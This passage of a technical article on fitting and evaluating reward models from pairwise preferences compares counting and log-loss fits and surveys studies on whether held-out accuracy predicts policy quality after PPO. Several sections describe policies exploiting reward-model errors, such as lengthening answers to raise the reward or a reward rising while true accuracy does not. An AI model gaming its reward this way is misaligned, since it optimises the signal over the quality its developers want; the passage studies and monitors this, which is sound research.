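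Relabeling the 60 disputed pairs is cheaper, taking 300 judgments at five new votes per pair. At a flip rate of 25%, we would expect a 36–24 split if the counted reward were right on 42 of the pairs. If it is, the majority of the new votes should favor it by about 40 to 20, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The new judges should see all the disputed pairs or a random sample of them, because relabeling only the pairs that one fit got wrong could only improve that fit's score.

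The calculation assumes that the disputed pairs are independent. If many of them come from the same few prompts, it overstates the evidence. In that case, resampling whole prompts at random and seeing how much the difference varies is better.

Cross-validation reuses the same data, so it needs care too. *Does cross-validation work in telling rankings apart?* (Sziklai, Baranyi and Héberger, 2024) combined three standard significance tests with five to ten folds in simulations with rankings of 7, 13 and 32 items. The Dietterich and Alpaydin tests raised few false alarms but often missed real differences. The Wilcoxon test with eight folds was the best compromise, although it raised more false alarms. The tests used each ranking's distance from a reference ranking, so their error rates may not carry over to tests on held-out comparisons.

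### Winning on accuracy and losing on log loss

The two test scores can favor different fits. Suppose the first fit orders 72% of test pairs correctly and predicts a 95% chance for its favorite every time. The second is right on 70%. It predicts 90% on half the pairs and 50% on the rest, and both predictions match the observed frequencies:

| Fit | Accuracy | Log loss | Log loss after rescaling |
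|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72% | 0.876 | 0.593 |
| Second | 70% | 0.509 | 0.509 |

Adding a temperature corrects the first fit's overconfidence, but the fit still does worse because it gives every pair the same gap and so cannot separate clear cases from close ones.

The first fit is better for picking one of two answers, if its lead in accuracy is real. The second is better for deciding when to ask a person, because it identifies the half of the pairs on which its choice is a guess.

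### Signs of trouble

Training agreement far above the limit implied by how often annotators agree with one another is a sign of overfitting. If they agree 63% of the time, even the correct reward should match only about 75% of their labels, or fewer if the flip rate varies between pairs. A fit that matches 70% of the training labels is therefore plausible, but one that matches 90% has probably learned many of the annotators' mistakes and needs fewer features, a stronger penalty or more data.

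Many different rewards may have the same best count, as in the example with five comparisons. For a new pair of answers, a mixed-integer program can find the largest and smallest reward gap that any reward with the best count allows. If the largest gap is positive and the smallest is negative, the data do not determine which answer is better, and the solver's choice is arbitrary. New comparisons should go to such pairs first.

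Rewards that keep growing under the log loss suggest that some group of items never lost to an item outside the group or, if the log loss on validation data is rising, that the model is overtrained. Under the smoothed count, growing rewards are normal unless the scale is fixed.

There is little evidence for an order that changes when we remove a few labels. In the thirty comparisons of A, B and C, counting puts A first, but it puts B first if we remove three of A's wins over B. Bradley-Terry puts B first, but it puts A first if we remove three of B's wins over A.

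For larger datasets, one can refit the reward on many random resamples of the prompts and record the share of refits in which the top item changes. This share can serve as a warning but not as a confidence level, because Jason Abrevaya and Jian Huang proved in 2005 that the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples data in this way, is not valid for the maximum score estimator.

### Does accuracy predict a good policy?

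Developers usually judge both criteria by accuracy on held-out comparisons. When the reward is used to train a policy, that accuracy is useful only if it predicts how good the policy will be.

Low agreement with people's preferences can signal a poor reward. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which studies how AI agents handle private information, reports that untrained judge models picked the response people preferred only 43–52% of the time, which is near chance. Using one of these judges directly as the reward made the policy worse than it was before training.

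Above that level, the answer depends on how the reward is used. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models on their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, then used each model to pick the best of 16 answers on other benchmarks. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.87.

The same benchmark predicted much less about training. The team used 17 reward models to train a policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before training. These are five of the 17 runs:

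| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family as the policy, highest score | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Same family, ordinary labels, lowest score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Same family, trained on flipped preferences | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Same family, trained on flipped preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Built on a different model | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

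Nine reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7 all produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model in the last row had the highest benchmark score of the 17 and was the best at picking answers, yet it barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the policy and the model that the reward model was built on. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint from several settings, which may have hidden some differences in how easy the rewards were to use.

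*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) found a similar difference between ways of fitting a reward. Two Bradley-Terry variants and a Gaussian model performed alike at picking the best of several answers. But under PPO, one of the Bradley-Terry variants and the Gaussian model quickly got worse because the policy learned to exploit their errors.

Other recent studies report weak correlations. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model in place of human judgment. The rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's improvement was below 0.4 for every language model, and sometimes negative. Scores on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether rewards follow individual users' preferences, had a rank correlation of 0.37 with results after PPO. The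 two older benchmarks in the same test had correlations of 0.03 and 0.14.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that write an explanation before choosing an answer. Two of the judges had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, for example 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3. The policy trained with the slightly more accurate judge collapsed, while the other policy kept improving. Across all the judges, the correlation between accuracy and policy quality was only 0.22 to 0.38. Counting a choice as correct only if the explanation also matched a reference raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96.

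The correlations are low partly because the judges were similarly accurate. On HelpSteer3, their accuracies were all between about 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range can hide a relationship that would be obvious if accuracies ranged from 55% to 75%. There were also few judges. But developers choosing between two fits of the same data also compare accuracies within a narrow range, so the weak correlation applies to them. The correction based on explanations doesn't apply to them, because an ordinary reward function outputs only a number.

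More accurate judges sometimes train worse policies. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared judges of creative writing that reason before choosing with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the immediate judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. In another experiment, a judge saved partway through its training, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the later version with 82.3%. All these results were measured against a large judge model that also answers immediately and may therefore favor judges that do the same. When a different model compared the policies in two of the settings, it showed no clear preference, choosing the ones trained by immediate judges in 42 of 80 cases.

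The opposite result exists too. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) trained a phone-operating agent with four sources of reward that decide whether a task succeeded:

| Source of reward | Accuracy | Agent's best success rate on easy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in rules | 94.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen | 88.8% | 39.9% |

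Here, success rose with the judges' accuracy. But these judges evaluate one attempt at a time, on tasks with a checkable outcome, and comparing two essays differs in both respects.

### Why equally accurate rewards train differently

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation. A policy learns from differences between the rewards of its own answers. If those rewards are nearly equal, there is little to learn from, even when their order is perfect. They proved that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

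(variance of the reward)^(−1/3)

where the variance is taken over the answers that the starting policy gives to a prompt. Making the variance a thousand times smaller therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer.

To test this, they treated a reward model as the true reward and shrank the gaps between its scores without changing their order, which produced a reward with 100% accuracy and a variance of 0.11. They also trained five ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models and put all the rewards on the same scale. The one with the highest variance, 0.63, was 66% accurate on the policy's own answers. Policies trained with less accurate rewards improved faster than the policy trained with the reward whose gaps had been shrunk. After one pass through the prompts, improvement correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers.

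The negative correlation may not be typical. It comes from six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate but uninformative. They point out that the relationship changes with the set of models. They also found that training for long enough with an inaccurate reward can lower the true reward.

Studies of judges that score answers against a list of requirements support the explanation. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an accurate judge with 8 billion parameters gave nearly the same score to every answer in a group. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters kept more variation and trained the best policy, though the researchers examined only eight groups of four answers per judge. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues had judges either mark each requirement true or false or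 rate it from 0 to 10. With the stronger of two judge models, ratings were less accurate in all four settings but led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings also produced fewer ties. Most improvements were small, such as from 0.261 to 0.269 on a medical benchmark.

Some errors in a reward may even help the policy improve. Shang and colleagues showed that a policy can get stuck on a mediocre answer that it already gives often, because small gains on a frequent answer outweigh large gains on a rare one. A reward that wrongly scores the mediocre answer very low can prevent this. They tried a version of accuracy that doesn't penalize a wrong order if the losing answers all score below the policy's current average reward. This version usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations were still below 0.4.

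All this affects counting more than the log loss, because counting agreements doesn't constrain the size of the gaps between rewards. None of these experiments compared a reward fitted by counting with one fitted by log loss. A difference of one or two points in held-out accuracy is therefore weak evidence about which of the two will train the better policy.

### Testing on the policy's own answers

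A developer who plans to train a policy should also test both fits on answers from that policy. To do this, the developer can sample several answers to each of a few hundred prompts, have people compare some of them, and measure each fit's accuracy on these comparisons. The developer can then put both rewards on the same scale and check how much each varies among answers to the same prompt. If the fits are still close, the developer can run a short training with each and have people compare the resulting policies without knowing which is which.

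The policy's answers change during training, so the test has to be repeated. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for questions with an answer key, so all 25,600 answers in each run could be checked. Its calibrated reward stayed, on average, 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps. If the reward had risen while accuracy had not, that would have suggested the policy was exploiting errors. Human preferences have no answer key, so the same check requires new comparisons at intervals.

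Answer length is easier to monitor. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. A developer who saves policies at intervals can return to an earlier one. In the creative writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 rating points between their best checkpoint and their last, and those trained with immediate judges lost 60.
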